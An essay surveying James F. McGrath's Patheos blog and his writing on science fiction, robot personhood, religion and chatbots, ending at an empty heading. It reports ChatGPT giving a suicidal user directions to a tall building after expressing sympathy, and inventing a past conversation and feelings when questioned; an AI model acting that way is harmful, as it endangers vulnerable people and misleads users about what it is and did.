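# James F. McGrath's blog Exploring Our Matrix on AI, robots and religion

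## The blog, its author and why he writes about science fiction

James F. McGrath is a New Testament scholar at Butler University in Indianapolis who has written a blog on religion since at least 2007. The blog was long called Exploring Our Matrix and is now called Religion Prof. It appears on Patheos, a website that hosts blogs and articles on many religions. Many of McGrath's posts are about the Bible, evolution and early Christianity, but for well over a decade he has also written about robots, artificial minds and science fiction, and he began writing about chatbots when they became widely used. He argues that a machine that thought and felt would raise a question of rights, but that today's chatbots imitate speech without understanding it. He also expects more harm from people who use AI than from machines that revolt.

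### McGrath's work and the history of the blog

McGrath holds the Clarence L. Goodwin Chair in New Testament Language and Literature. His early books are about the Gospel of John and monotheism in early Judaism and Christianity. His academic work on science fiction grew out of teaching. In the preface and introduction to *Theology and Science Fiction*, McGrath (2016) recalls that Butler's core curriculum required him to teach outside his usual field, and that in 2003 he developed a course on religion and science fiction. It began as a first-year colloquium and became an upper-level elective, which he has offered every few years since. He then wrote a conference paper on the film *The Matrix* and later edited a collection of essays, *Religion and Science Fiction* (2011), with contributors from literature, history, music and anthropology. His own chapter, "Robots, Rights, and Religion", is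 about artificial minds. *Theology and Science Fiction* was the first book on the subject that he wrote alone. In 2025 he and the computer scientist Ankur Gupta published *Real Intelligence*, a book about teaching in the era of generative AI.

McGrath told the website TheoFantastique, in an interview about the 2011 collection, that he was a fan of science fiction long before he studied it. He writes about AI as a scholar of religion who knows the genre's stories very well. Gupta brought technical expertise to their published work together.

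McGrath was already blogging on Butler's server in May 2007. His 2008 post on Carl Sagan's lectures on religion, *Advice for those buying a used religion*, reposted an entry from his "old blog" and linked to that month's archive. By July 2007 he was posting on Blogger, where the blog was called Exploring Our Matrix. It later joined the blog network of *The Christian Century*, a mainline Protestant magazine, and moved to Patheos around the start of the 2010s. In *Hello, Patheos!*, McGrath assured readers that only the location was changing, not his interests or sense of humor. A University of Virginia list of online publications on religion describes Patheos as a large collection of blogs covering virtually all religious perspectives, so he writes there alongside Muslims, Zen Buddhists and evangelical historians.

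The old name alludes to *The Matrix* (1999), a film in which machines keep human beings in a simulated world that nearly all of them take for reality. McGrath (2010), in *The Desert of the Real*, examined how the film and its sequels combine Christian, Buddhist and philosophical ideas into something distinct from any of their sources. He presumably meant the blog's title to encourage readers to look harder at the world they take for granted. By January 2015 he thought the reference had become rather dated, and he asked for suggestions, including silly ones (McGrath, 2015). Another blogger, Anthony Le Donne, offered ten, including "Dinosaurs with Saddles" and "The Epistle of St. James the Nonplussed". Few of the people who replied thought the blog needed a new name.

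The blog got a new name anyway, though gradually. McGrath still used the old name in April 2015, in a post called *Exploring Our Matrix On Mobile Devices* (2015), and the blog's address on Patheos seems to have changed from "exploringourmatrix" to "religionprof" around the middle of that year. The new name describes his job and matches ReligionProf, the handle he uses on Twitter (now X), YouTube and other services. In January 2016 another blogger still listed Exploring Our Matrix as a favorite, in *How Can You Tell When your Religious Liberties are being Violated?* (2016). Patheos now files even posts from 2007 under the newer address, so a post's address doesn't show what the blog was called when McGrath wrote it.

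### Why a biblical scholar reads science fiction

McGrath introduced himself to newcomers from the *Christian Century* network in a post titled *Christian Century Blogs*, where he listed science fiction among his subjects, along with evolution, creationism and the historical figure of Jesus. He gave much the same list when he joined Patheos. Neither list includes artificial intelligence. He came to write about robots through science fiction, and his reasons for taking the genre seriously underlie much of what he later says about machines.

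One of those reasons comes from his view of Christianity. In *Choosing a motto* (2007), an early post from the Blogger years, he chose a passage by the German theologian Rudolf Bultmann, who thought that nobody living with modern science can still accept the New Testament's picture of the world. McGrath agreed, but denied that this counts against Christianity. He wrote that believers in every age have to work out what the heart of their faith is and how to express it in their own time. That view makes stories about future science an obvious thing for him to read.

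McGrath prefers to ask how science fiction stories themselves handle theological ideas, whether those ideas belong to the author or only to the characters. Many religious readers instead look for "Christ figures" and turn films into illustrations of doctrine. He calls merely noticing parallels the most superficial treatment of the topic, and warns that readers easily impose a religious framework on a story and so distort both the story and the religion.

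McGrath's own opening example draws a parallel. A light shines from the sky, and beings descend, seize a man and carry him up. There he learns that good and evil beings are at war above the earth and meddle in its affairs, and that human history is heading for a terrible end. Back on the ground he writes a book, and many people scoff. McGrath asks whether this is a modern tale of alien abduction or an ancient apocalypse, a type of religious writing in which a seer receives secrets from heaven, and it could be either. McGrath (2012) made an earlier version of the comparison in his introduction to *Religion and Science Fiction*, matching the television series *The X-Files* with the Ethiopic Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish apocalypse. Both include interbreeding between humans and celestial beings, advanced technology handed down from above, and a lone figure who warns that it will all end in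 disaster. He infers that one tradition of storytelling runs from the ancient texts to the modern ones. The similar plots support this only in part, since storytellers can arrive at the same plot independently, but they do make it hard to treat science fiction as unrelated to the work of a scholar of ancient religion.

McGrath's fuller argument borrows from Ian Barbour, a well-known writer on science and religion, who distinguished four ways of relating the two: conflict, independence, dialogue and integration. McGrath applies the scheme to theology and science fiction and rejects the first two options. Science fiction, as he defines it here, imagines humanity's future and the part science will play in it. Anyone who sees an inherent conflict between it and theology must therefore hold that humanity will have to choose between science and religion. Some authors have portrayed that future,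 but this does not make it likely or desirable. Anyone who thinks theology and science fiction are unrelated implies that either science or religion has nothing useful to contribute to the future. Dialogue is therefore the minimum, but McGrath recommends integration, in which theologians draw on science fiction and storytellers draw on theology. The publisher's summary of *Theology and Science Fiction* (2016) makes the strongest version of this claim, that people will best find answers to humanity's biggest questions by using both together.

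As evidence for integration, McGrath writes that the most interesting science fiction, from its beginnings to the present, has theological themes at its core. This requires understanding theology broadly, as asking questions about existence, transcendence and meaning. A few pages earlier he had defined it more narrowly, as systematic thought about one's own beliefs on religious matters. The broad definition makes his claim almost impossible to refute, because almost any ambitious novel asks about existence and meaning, including novels by convinced atheists. Under the narrow definition, the claim is much more interesting but probably false of many classics. His argument by elimination also has a gap, because an author can leave religion out of a story about a space station without claiming that religion has no future.

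His more modest and practical argument is more convincing, and it does not depend on a definition of theology. He told TheoFantastique that science fiction is good at creating situations that are impossible with present technology but let people explore moral and philosophical questions. Philosophers invent such situations too. He cites Daniel Dennett's "Where Am I?", which he describes as essentially a science fiction story written to make a philosophical point. When an android is put on trial in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the audience has to ask what makes anyone a person. Asking this may prepare people for a technology that does not yet exist, and it also makes them examine what they already believe about themselves.

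That question is about personhood, the standing of a being that has its own moral claims and perhaps legal rights. Adult humans are persons on almost every view, but people disagree about what else is. Many people think personhood depends on consciousness, which means having experiences. Transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology, also raises religious questions, because its followers hope engineering will give them some of what believers have hoped to receive from God.

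Science fiction also gives scholars of religion a record of changing attitudes. McGrath observes that in the original *Star Trek*, an apparently religion-free crew meets either peoples as advanced as itself or primitive ones who are still superstitious. In the later series *Deep Space Nine*, nearly every species has a religious outlook, and the writers leave some seemingly supernatural events without a scientific explanation. He takes the difference as a sign of a wider cultural shift in the decades between the two series.

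### How the blog works

In *The Blogging Revolution*, a 2010 talk to the Society of Biblical Literature, McGrath described blogging with another writer's formula, "Reading + Writing + Linking + Commenting", and added that posts appear in order of date. He argued that a scholar at a small teaching university may have no colleague in the same field, and that other people's blogs partly make up for the lack. Discussion in the comments can also last for days, while a conference allows only a few minutes of questions. He also wanted to reach people who would never enter his classroom. On the blog he had argued against young-earth creationists and "mythicists", who deny that there was a historical Jesus, and he said he knew of individuals who had changed their minds. In *Biblioblogging Our Matrix*, a journal article on academic blogging in biblical studies, McGrath (2010) noted that such blogs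 bring peer-reviewed work and popular writing close together. He compared the typical blog to a newspaper column, in which someone whom readers credit, rightly or wrongly, with expertise gives an opinion. That qualification matters when he writes about software rather than the Gospels.

Many of the posts are notes on films and television, including one on the robot film *Chappie*. In another, *Doctor Who: The Brain of Morbius* (2015), McGrath connects an old serial with the "brain in a vat", a philosophers' thought experiment about a brain that lives on outside its body. Other posts gather links from around the web, a format he was using by 2009 in *Around the Blogosphere in a Time Loop*.

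McGrath often asks his readers questions. In 2007 he quoted Bultmann and asked whether the motto suited him and what theirs would be. In 2015 he asked them how the site worked on their phones and promised to pass their answers on to the technicians. He also takes up discussions that began elsewhere. *Relegated to the Fringe (The Bloggersation Continues)* (2008) continues a dispute with another blogger, and in *Failure to Respond (to Things Around the Blogosphere)* (2011) he catches up with several people who had written about him and not yet had a reply. Years later, a debate on Reddit prompted him to set out his view of chatbots.

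McGrath posts often, and many of his posts are short. Between the afternoon of January 2 and the evening of January 4, 2015, he published ten items. Two retold episodes of the television series *Lost*, two pointed to conference videos and two dealt with the name of the blog. The rest were a cartoon, a quotation, a link to a digital library and an apology for crediting a saying to the wrong work by the early Christian writer Origen. Posts like these record what caught his eye on a given day and seldom show a considered position, so it would be a mistake to infer one from a two-line remark about a robot.

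### The links of February 2023

A post of February 23, 2023 shows that the format is useful but that little can safely be inferred from it. When it appeared, ChatGPT had been open to the public for less than three months. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text that fits what came before. A chatbot is a program that uses such a model to converse.

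*AI & ChatGPT Roundup, and Religion Once The Ice Melts* (2023) opens with a documentary about Greenland. McGrath then mentions his upcoming lecture on AI and his new novelette about a church facing declining membership and the arrival of robots and AI. He follows this with about three dozen links. Several relate to his profession: ChatGPT's attempts at ancient Greek, a conversation with it about the Hebrew text of Ecclesiastes, sermons it wrote, and a student who used it to cheat in a course on AI ethics. Others concern an AI-controlled fighter jet, a summit on "killer robots", a condolence message composed with ChatGPT, and Spotify's AI disc jockey.

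McGrath adds very little to most of the links. Many appear only as a title, often the linked piece's own. "Microsoft's new AI really does herald a global threat" is one of these titles and does not state McGrath's own opinion. He does not say whether he finds the warning sound, or compare it with the piece by the writer John Warner, much higher on the list, whose message he sums up as more opportunity than threat. He does not comment on headlines about Bing's chatbot wanting to be alive, though he has firm views on whether such words mean anything. His choice of links suggests what he was following, with churches and classrooms near the top and weapons also included, but it does not show how he ranked the dangers.

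McGrath links to a piece about magazines swamped with machine-written stories and admits that he had not thought of that problem, a sign that he was still learning the subject in public. He also comments on the news that ChatGPT may paraphrase a source without citing it, which he finds "not surprising, given what it is and how it works". That remark relies on an account of how a language model produces a sentence, which he does not give in the post.

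## Robots as persons and humans as makers

McGrath was writing about artificial minds some fifteen years before he wrote about ChatGPT. Most of his earlier work concerns androids in film and television, and what people would owe a machine that had a mind. He sets out his argument about these obligations in "Robots, Rights, and Religion", his chapter in the 2011 collection, and returns to them on the blog.

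### The argument for asking about rights

McGrath begins *Robots, Rights and Religion* (2011) by observing that science fiction often becomes fact quickly, but had not done so with artificial intelligence. Some people still predicted that machine minds indistinguishable from human ones would arrive soon, while many in the field had become far more skeptical. A few objected to the whole idea because they disliked what it seemed to imply about human persons.

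McGrath's example is a joke in Amit Goswami's *The Self-Aware Universe* (1993). Goswami wrote that if scientists like the computing pioneer Alan Turing were right that people would one day build genuinely intelligent, personal machines, society would need an "Organization for the Equality of Human and Artificial Intelligence", or OEHAI. But if the machines are persons, as Goswami granted for the sake of argument, equal rights for them are not absurd and the joke fails. McGrath therefore treats the organization as a real possibility. He concludes that if we can make machines that think, feel or become self-aware, it will be "imperative" to ask about their rights as persons.

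McGrath says only that people would have to ask about the machines' rights, not that they would have to grant them every right that humans have. But he joins thinking, feeling and self-awareness with "and/or", so any one of them is enough to raise the question. That is easy to accept for feeling, since a being that can suffer can be a victim, but harder to accept for thinking alone. Software already does much of what people used to call thinking, and presumably most of its users don't believe they owe it anything.

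If feeling is enough, the argument also applies to the many animals that feel. Some people welcome this. James Hughes, a transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, said in The Daily Beast's *The New Religions Obsessed with A.I* that transhumanists want moral standing to depend on levels of consciousness, whether in an enhanced human, an animal or a machine. Anyone who rejects that for animals has a reason to doubt it for androids too.

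Another premise, left unstated, is that a being's standing depends on what it can do or undergo, not on what it is made of. A religious critic can reject this and say that a human being is a person because God has given that human a soul, which no engineer can install. McGrath raises the matter of souls as a question, which appears in the summary of his 2016 book: could an android have a soul, or count as a person with rights? Micah Redding, co-founder of the Christian Transhumanist Association, told The Daily Beast that a God who can grant souls to carbon-based life can also grant them to silicon-based life. Redding's reply shows that belief in souls doesn't rule out machine persons, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether a particular machine has a soul.

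McGrath also takes up in the chapter the practical difficulty of telling a person from a good imitation of one. He had been thinking about it at least since *Those lying, cheating, self-preserving androids*, a post apparently from August 2007, on an episode of the television series *Masters of Science Fiction*. In the episode, a lawyer argues that an android named Jerry is human. Jerry's makers gave it only limited intelligence, since its job was to clear minefields and explode in the process, so the lawyer can't appeal to its intellect. He points out that Jerry lies, cheats, sacrifices another android to save itself, and likes Christmas music. He adds that he believes in God and sees a spark of the divine in Jerry. He reasons that humans have that spark because God made them in his image, so whatever humans make in their own image has it too.

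McGrath thought the episode was wonderful and connected it with his research, but he did not say that the lawyer had convinced him. The appeal to Jerry's vices has the merit of separating personhood from intelligence, because a test of intelligence would exclude human infants. But it is weak evidence of an inner life, because a program can act to keep itself running without minding whether it succeeds. The theological argument is too broad, because it would also give a divine spark to statues, which sculptors make in the human image.

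McGrath raised all this in 2011, when no such machine existed, because people tend to wait for a technology to arrive and then scramble to react. Something close to Goswami's joke happened in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, had become sentient, and hired a lawyer to represent it. Most experts thought Lemoine was wrong, and McGrath denies that chatbots are conscious. But the demand for rights came before anyone had agreed on how to judge it, which is what McGrath had warned about.

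### Robots of disputable status

McGrath's argument covers what follows if a machine has a mind, but it gives no guidance for the period when informed people disagree about whether a machine has one. In *AI News* (2021), a collection of links, he quoted at length from a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel about this problem.

Suppose a company sells a million household robots, and experts disagree about whether the robots have experiences. Treating the robots as property and giving them full rights both risk catastrophe. If the law treats them as property, their owners can work them without rest and erase them when a newer model comes out. If the robots do have experiences like ours, this would be a moral wrong on a scale that Schwitzgebel compares to the Holocaust, many times over. Full rights would sometimes require people to put a robot's interests ahead of a human's, and perhaps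 to let a human die to save two robots. If the robots feel nothing, any humans who die this way will have died for the sake of machines. Schwitzgebel thinks that in the extreme case humanity could risk its own existence by granting such rights.

Schwitzgebel proposes that developers avoid building robots whose moral status is debatable, and make only systems that clearly don't deserve human-like rights or systems that all reasonable people agree do. He and Mara Garza had earlier named this the "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle". He doubts that it would hold, because governments and companies would all have to give up a profitable technology over a disputed moral question.

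Another weakness of the policy is that developers could follow it only if they knew in advance which designs were disputable, and people disagree about that because they hold different theories of consciousness. On some theories no computer could be conscious, so there may be no machine that all reasonable people would recognize as a person. The dilemma is also hardest when the only options are full rights and no rights. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals without giving them human rights, and lawmakers could protect robots in a similar way. This would reduce both risks, although a robot with a mind like ours would still get far less than it deserved.

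McGrath called Schwitzgebel's piece "important" but did not say whether he agreed with it. He was willing to disagree with others in the same post, where he said that Ian Paul's arguments for printed Bibles didn't convince him. He may have agreed with Schwitzgebel, or only found the problem worth sharing. He also endorsed Juli Gittinger's book on personhood in science fiction, calling its subject one of the most puzzling and ethically challenging questions there is, and reprinted the endorsement in his post *ReligionProf Podcast with Juli Gittinger*. In the 2011 chapter, McGrath, like Schwitzgebel, wants people to think before building, but he advises them to explore the question early and does not tell anyone to stop.

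### Makers, parents and children

McGrath's posts on two films from 2015 move from the machine's rights to the people who make it. *Chappie* is about a police robot that gains consciousness and grows up among criminals. In his post *Chappie* (2015), McGrath says the film conveys a point he had also tried to make in his chapter, that the most frightening thing about artificial intelligences is that they will resemble us "in all our shortcomings". This reverses the usual fear that a machine mind would be cold and alien. Chappie learns to steal from the people who raise him, but he also learns love from them, and McGrath gives this equal weight. He says the film shows that a criminal family can still love a child, and that children can transform their parents' lives and achieve great things despite their early influences.

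In the film Chappie, Deon puts the robot he makes conscious in a body that will fail within days. McGrath asks why a benevolent creator would make a creation that is destined to die, a question people have long asked about God. Deon can answer that he did his best with what he had, because he had to use a damaged robot with a battery he couldn't replace. Believers in an all-powerful God can't offer that excuse on God's behalf, and have to look for some good that mortality makes possible. An engineer who deliberately gave a conscious machine a short life, perhaps to sell replacements, could not appeal to either limited means or a greater good.

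McGrath ends by asking readers whether the film is mainly about artificial intelligence or even more about families, love and how human children need people to care for them. He phrases the question to make the second reading sound more likely, but allows that the message may apply to AIs in the future.

He had drawn the same comparison eight weeks earlier in *Prophets of the Technological Future* (2015), which opens with *Ex Machina*, a film about a programmer who meets a humanlike AI and its inventor. McGrath observes that whenever people imagine the creation of sentient beings, in Genesis or in science fiction, the creatures "never fail to rebel". He suggests that Genesis may have shaped the later stories, or that both may reflect what people know about children, who are made in their parents' image and have to rise up against parental authority to become themselves.

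"Never" is too strong. Isaac Asimov wrote many robots who serve people loyally, and the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* wants to become more human. Still, the pattern is common enough to need explaining, and Greek myth gives some support to the second explanation. Cronus overthrows his father and Zeus then overthrows Cronus, and these stories do not depend on Genesis. McGrath doesn't mention other possible causes. A servant who always obeys makes for a dull plot. And the word "robot" comes from a Czech play of 1920, *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt against the people who exploit them, so some of these stories may owe more to the fear of an uprising by slaves or workers than to family life.

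If a created mind rebels because it is growing up, as a child does, its makers should expect some defiance and try to raise it well. But human children are born with an evolved capacity for sympathy, and a good upbringing builds on it. The makers of an artificial mind would have to supply that capacity as well as the upbringing, and kindness alone might not produce it. McGrath and Ankur Gupta later addressed more directly how to give machines ethics in "Writing a Moral Code".

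### Copied minds and technological prophets

Transhumanists hope that a person could escape death by moving into a machine, and the film *Chappie* includes this idea. Deon says nobody can move consciousness because nobody knows what it is. Chappie works out how to do it anyway and transfers the dying Deon into a robot. Deon then saves Chappie the same way. Chappie has also kept a backup of Yolandi, the woman he calls his mommy, and after her burial he builds her a new body.

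McGrath retells these scenes in his post without saying whether a person could survive this way. The difficulty is that Chappie recorded Yolandi while she was alive. If he had started up the robot then, there would have been two of them, and the woman would not have felt that she was now in the robot. Her later death doesn't obviously change who the robot is. A transhumanist can reply that a person is a pattern of memories and character, and survives wherever the pattern does. On that view both would have been Yolandi, which is strange but perhaps not impossible.

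McGrath knew this debate well. *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009), his review of a collection edited by the philosopher Susan Schneider, lists among the book's topics whether the transhumanist hope of downloading thoughts into a machine makes sense. He praises that part of the book as especially insightful but doesn't answer the question himself. The passage he quotes is about responsibility. In it, George Annas complains that people let science take them where it will, although "science has no will", and urges humans to take command.

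McGrath treats the best-known futurists just as briefly. The rest of his *Ex Machina* post links to other people's views, and he doesn't argue with any of them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that people will be God-like cyborgs within 200 years. An article explains the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological progress keeps speeding up because each advance helps to produce the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in a talk what happens when computers become smarter than we are. McGrath also links to an article by a transhumanist candidate for president and to one that looks at Silicon Valley's outlook in religious terms.

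McGrath comments only through the title, which calls the three prophets, and by filing the post under eschatology, the branch of theology about the end of the world. He probably meant "prophets" with some skepticism, since in the 2011 chapter he had used "prophesy" for people who kept announcing that humanlike machines were almost here. The label doesn't fit all three equally well. Biblical prophets often warned of a disaster so that their hearers would change course and avoid it. Bostrom's warnings resemble that, while Kurzweil's curves are closer to a timetable.

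McGrath also discussed AI with The Daily Beast. The article is undated, but it mentions a television interview with the robot Sophia from the same week, which places it in late October 2017. McGrath said he was interested in the potential for an AI, our own creation, to transcend us. He said it was "not hard to imagine" that AIs might then become teachers to whom people look for answers they can't find themselves, "including about God". He immediately added that monotheistic religions have historically held that a creation can never be greater than its creator, which makes the remark read less like a forecast or a hope than it would if quoted alone.

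That traditional answer concerns God, who in monotheism made everything, and it does not obviously apply to human makers. Students surpass their teachers, and a chess program easily beats the people who wrote it. McGrath also mentioned an ancient alternative. Gnostics believed that a lesser being, the demiurge, had made the material world, and that humans could rise above this maker because they come from a higher source. McGrath has edited and translated a scripture of the Mandaeans, whose Gnostic religion survives today. In a Gnostic story about AI, humans would be the demiurge, and McGrath said it was no surprise that Gnostic themes often appear in science fiction about AI. He did not say that anyone should take religious instruction from a machine, and he has since warned about idolatry in connection with AI.

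### Androids in church

If some androids were persons, religious communities would have to decide how to treat them. *Jumble sales of the apocalypse* (2016), a humorous column by Simon Jenkins in Reformed Magazine, quotes McGrath asking whether an android could be baptized ("assuming that rust is not an issue"), receive communion, become a priest or minister, lift its hands in worship, or speak in tongues. Churches disagree about who may receive communion or be ordained, and an android would force each of them to explain the basis for its rule.

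McGrath expects denominations to divide over androids much as they have divided before. In a passage from the chapter that appears in Gizmodo's *Would Artificially Intelligent Androids Be Religious Fundamentalists?*, he predicts that some would see no reason to welcome androids, while others would extend their existing emphasis on inclusion to artificial people. He also imagines religious groups paying to mass-produce androids with a built-in leaning toward their own practices, so that theirs would become the faith with the most adherents. The scheme would undermine itself, because androids that were not persons would not add to a group's membership, and the makers of those that were persons would have fixed their religion before they could consider it, which most churches would not call faith.

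The same passage addresses a fear that androids would be extremely literal-minded and so make ideal fundamentalists. McGrath thinks this very unlikely, because fundamentalists claim to take the whole Bible literally but none of them does, and a strictly literal android would soon notice and reject them. He worries more that it might then try to enforce every biblical law in detail. The argument is clever, but its android comes from older science fiction. Chatbots readily produce metaphors and symbolic readings, whether or not they understand them, so a machine that reads scripture no longer seems naturally prone to literalism.

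The theologian Marius Dorobantu asked in 2024 whether robots could be authentically religious and found, to his surprise, that theology leaves more room for it than evolutionary science does. A God who is free and seeks relationships could take an interest in any conscious creature with enough intellectual, relational and moral ability. But Dorobantu follows the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, on whose account human religion began with ritual, song and trance in small groups, rather than with beliefs. Moving together releases endorphins, which dull pain and strengthen bonds between people. Doctrine came much later, when people in large settlements had to trust many more others than the 150 or so one person can keep track of, and it never replaced the older practices. A robot would have neither the body nor the needs that gave rise to human religion.

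This counts against part of what McGrath says. His literal-minded android comes to religion by reading and reasoning, which Dunbar treats as only the upper layer of religion. Dorobantu also expects a conscious robot to be profoundly unlike us, with other senses, much faster thought and perhaps complete knowledge of its own workings. Such a robot would not share all our shortcomings, because many of them come from fear, fatigue and not knowing ourselves. McGrath's claim that robots would share them holds up better if it is about conduct, since a system that learns from human writing can repeat human prejudices without the feelings that underlie them in people.

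For the same reason, Dorobantu warns against judging a machine's faith by how human it sounds. LaMDA called itself a "spiritual person", which helped convince Lemoine, but a program that has learned from religious texts can produce such a sentence whether or not it has experiences. Jerry's lawyer would face the same problem with a chatbot that lied or claimed to like Christmas music. This does not refute the argument about rights, which requires a machine to think, feel or be self-aware but does not require it to be religious or resemble us. A very alien mind could still suffer, though people would find its suffering much harder to recognize.

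## Why he says chatbots imitate speech without understanding it

*Can an AI Write a Better Bible?* (2018), which McGrath wrote nearly five years before ChatGPT appeared, responds to an article predicting that an AI god would emerge by 2042 and write its own bible. The article's writer was impressed by a program that imitated the King James Version. McGrath called its output "vaguely biblesque-sounding blather", but added that even better imitation would not show understanding. Programs could already analyze hit songs and produce similar ones, yet none could appreciate music. He thought the most exciting time would come when a machine could be moved by a religion, rather than when it could create one.

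Chatbots now write much better imitation scripture than that, so the complaint about quality is out of date. The distinction between producing something and appreciating it is still relevant, and McGrath's later account of chatbots depends on it.

### Language as a game

McGrath gives this account most fully in *Understanding LLMs* (2025). He argues that an LLM learns language the way other programs learn chess or Go. It learns the rules, and which moves succeed, from a huge number of examples. Language allows far more moves than chess, but the same approach works with enough examples and computing power. In a conversation, the chatbot wins when people rate its answer highly or keep talking to it.

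A chess program seems to want to win because its moves resemble those of a person who does, but it can win without wanting to, and the resemblance is no reason to think it would mind losing. McGrath says the same of a chatbot that writes that it is curious or sorry. The chatbot learned from text written by people who were curious or sorry, and it produces similar text where similar text fits.

McGrath says chatbots are right so often because human speech contains a great deal of information. People who mention the capital of France usually call it Paris, so a program that continues their sentences in the usual way will too. On this account, a chatbot produces true and false statements by the same process, and a false statement that suits the conversation still counts as a good response. Errors therefore result from the design, and McGrath says nobody can ever make an LLM guarantee accurate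 output.

The account explains why a chatbot can be fluent and confident while it is wrong, which surprises people who expect it to work like a database. But McGrath's conclusion about errors is stronger than his argument supports. A human expert can't guarantee accuracy either, and developers may be able to make errors rare even if they can't eliminate them. The comparison with chess also partly undercuts his argument. AlphaZero, one of the strongest chess programs of its time, became better than any human player by playing against itself and learning from its wins and losses, rather than by copying people. If developers reward an LLM for correct answers, they are training it to be correct as well as to imitate speech.

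### Why "I" misleads users

McGrath's post *ChatGPT Can Interpret Speaking in Tongues?* applies the argument to a report that ChatGPT told someone who spoke in tongues that they were speaking ancient Sumerian. Speaking in tongues is ecstatic speech, common in Pentecostal and charismatic churches. McGrath is confident that ChatGPT was only generating a plausible reply, because many studies have found that such speech lacks the patterns of human language.

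McGrath advises against arguing with a believer about Sumerian, because the believer may trust the AI over even a linguist who knows the language, thinking it more accurate and less biased. He would rather explain how the technology works, but he thinks the chatbot's use of "I" makes this harder. Until recently, only conscious beings produced original speech or spoke in the first person, so people who read "I think" or "I feel" naturally assume that someone is thinking or feeling. Adapting a joke about Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", McGrath writes that an LLM "does not think, therefore it should not am", though it still speaks as "I".

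His grimmest example comes from Reddit. A user who felt suicidal asked ChatGPT for directions to a tall building. It replied that it felt bad for them and then gave the directions. McGrath says this output should have made clear that ChatGPT felt nothing. The case does show that a chatbot can produce words of sympathy and then continue in a way that a sympathetic person would not.

McGrath also uses translation to illustrate chatbots' lack of understanding. Many replies can suit a remark, but far fewer translations suit a sentence, so mistakes that go unnoticed in conversation show up in translation. An AI may choose a meaning that a word can have but that makes no sense in context. Translation is a good way to expose a chatbot's mistakes, but human beginners make the same mistake even though they understand at least some of what they read. McGrath is inconsistent about how good the translations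 are. In the tongues post he says Google Translate is better than ChatGPT, or at least no worse, but in *Understanding LLMs* he had written that LLMs regularly do better than Google Translate when they have the necessary language patterns.

### His trials of chatbots

That judgment came from his own experiments. ChatGPT had given decent translations of some Greek inscriptions and papyrus fragments, but McGrath wondered whether it was translating them or adapting existing translations. So he tried a text about John the Baptist by the Byzantine writer Symeon Metaphrastes that had never appeared in English. ChatGPT mixed accurate translation with invention and confidently but wrongly attributed the text to John Chrysostom. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did a similar job. It recognized the text as Byzantine Greek but could not name the author. McGrath compares the results to the work of a good but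 only partly informed student who is determined to get an A. Since there was no English version to copy, the accurate parts show that the programs had learned something about Greek that they could apply to unfamiliar sentences.

Claude impressed McGrath more when he suggested reading Jesus's parable of the wise and foolish virgins as a riddle about shared resources. It filled in the details of an interpretation he had not seen in print, though he acknowledged that someone had probably thought of it before. He then asked Claude how it felt about the conversation, and it answered that it found such exchanges "genuinely stimulating". When he asked whether this was a metaphor, a linguistic pattern or an experience, it backed away from the claim and later said it had not experienced any stimulation. In a second conversation, he asked whether it knew it had no emotions by perceiving this or because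 its training data included statements that AI has none. Claude conceded that it was not relying on introspection and said it could not be certain either way.

McGrath compares this to a magic trick, which works because people watch the magician's words instead of his hands. He tells readers to notice that Claude keeps opening with a promise to be direct and closing with a question that makes the user do the work. This is sound advice, but a chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no better evidence than its claim to have them. McGrath doesn't always apply the same caution to denials, since he told Claude that another LLM had "confirmed" that LLMs are not conscious.

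One exchange counts against McGrath's view. He said that Claude had immediately denied having feelings when he first asked. Claude replied that it had not, and correctly quoted its earlier answer. If Claude were only imitating speech to win approval, it would have been easier to agree with him.

McGrath ends the post by conceding that what LLMs do "may even deserve to be called 'thinking'". He notes that his own sentences also arrive fully formed, and that he doesn't know beforehand exactly what he will say. But he insists that an LLM cannot begin an inquiry out of curiosity, enjoy a discovery or recognize its significance. He puts "thinking" in quotation marks, perhaps because, by his 2011 argument, a machine that thought in the full sense would raise the question of rights.

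Five days later he published another long conversation, *Motorbikes Don't Have Windows* (2025). He opened with the title to see what ChatGPT would do with something surreal. It agreed, talked about the freedom of riding and asked whether he liked motorbikes. When he asked why it wanted to know, it said it was "just curious". He asked what curiosity felt like, and it described a surge of excitement and said it had recently talked with someone about using AI to interpret ancient texts. When he asked about the outcome, it gave him one. Much later, under repeated questioning, it said it had no feelings.

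ChatGPT handled the Bible better. When McGrath asked about Mark 9:49, "everyone will be salted with fire", it connected the saying with sacrifice. He asked where Jesus had been discussing sacrifice, and then whether textual criticism, the comparison of manuscripts, was relevant. It mentioned only after the second question that some manuscripts add a clause about sacrifice, and said this clause had been in the background of its earlier answer. It also recognized an allusion to Genesis when he asked if it had eaten from the tree of knowledge. McGrath thought it handled the biblical material admirably, but not his request for a poem in the style of Dylan Thomas, who broke the linguistic norms that an LLM learns to follow.

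ChatGPT recommended Go as "a game of profound beauty, simplicity, and depth", and McGrath asked how it could say that if it had never played. It answered that people who had played Go describe it that way. ChatGPT had written as if from experience, whereas people who recommend places they know only from books usually say so.

*John's Adoptionist Christology?* (2025) describes a test McGrath ran in March 2025, when he asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok for a literature review on whether the Gospel of John is adoptionist. Adoptionism holds that Jesus was a human being whom God raised to the status of Son. McGrath thinks John can plausibly be read this way, and his first academic article, in 1996, was on the topic. Grok consulted Wikipedia and popular religious websites. Perplexity relied heavily on an evangelical site and missed the relevant scholarship. ChatGPT asked a follow-up question and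 worked for much longer, and McGrath saw it searching for "McGrath 1996". It found the article through another scholar's blog and listed it in a good bibliography.

ChatGPT then concluded that John is overwhelmingly not adoptionist. McGrath suspected that both the bibliography and the conclusion came from a blog post by Michael Kok, so that "Kok's judgment becomes ChatGPT's judgment". He inferred that an LLM's literature review can be no better than the best human work freely available online. One prompt can't establish a general limit, and the test suggests that some failures can be fixed. Three products built on the same kind of technology gave very different results, apparently because one searched longer and found better sources.

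### The Reddit debate

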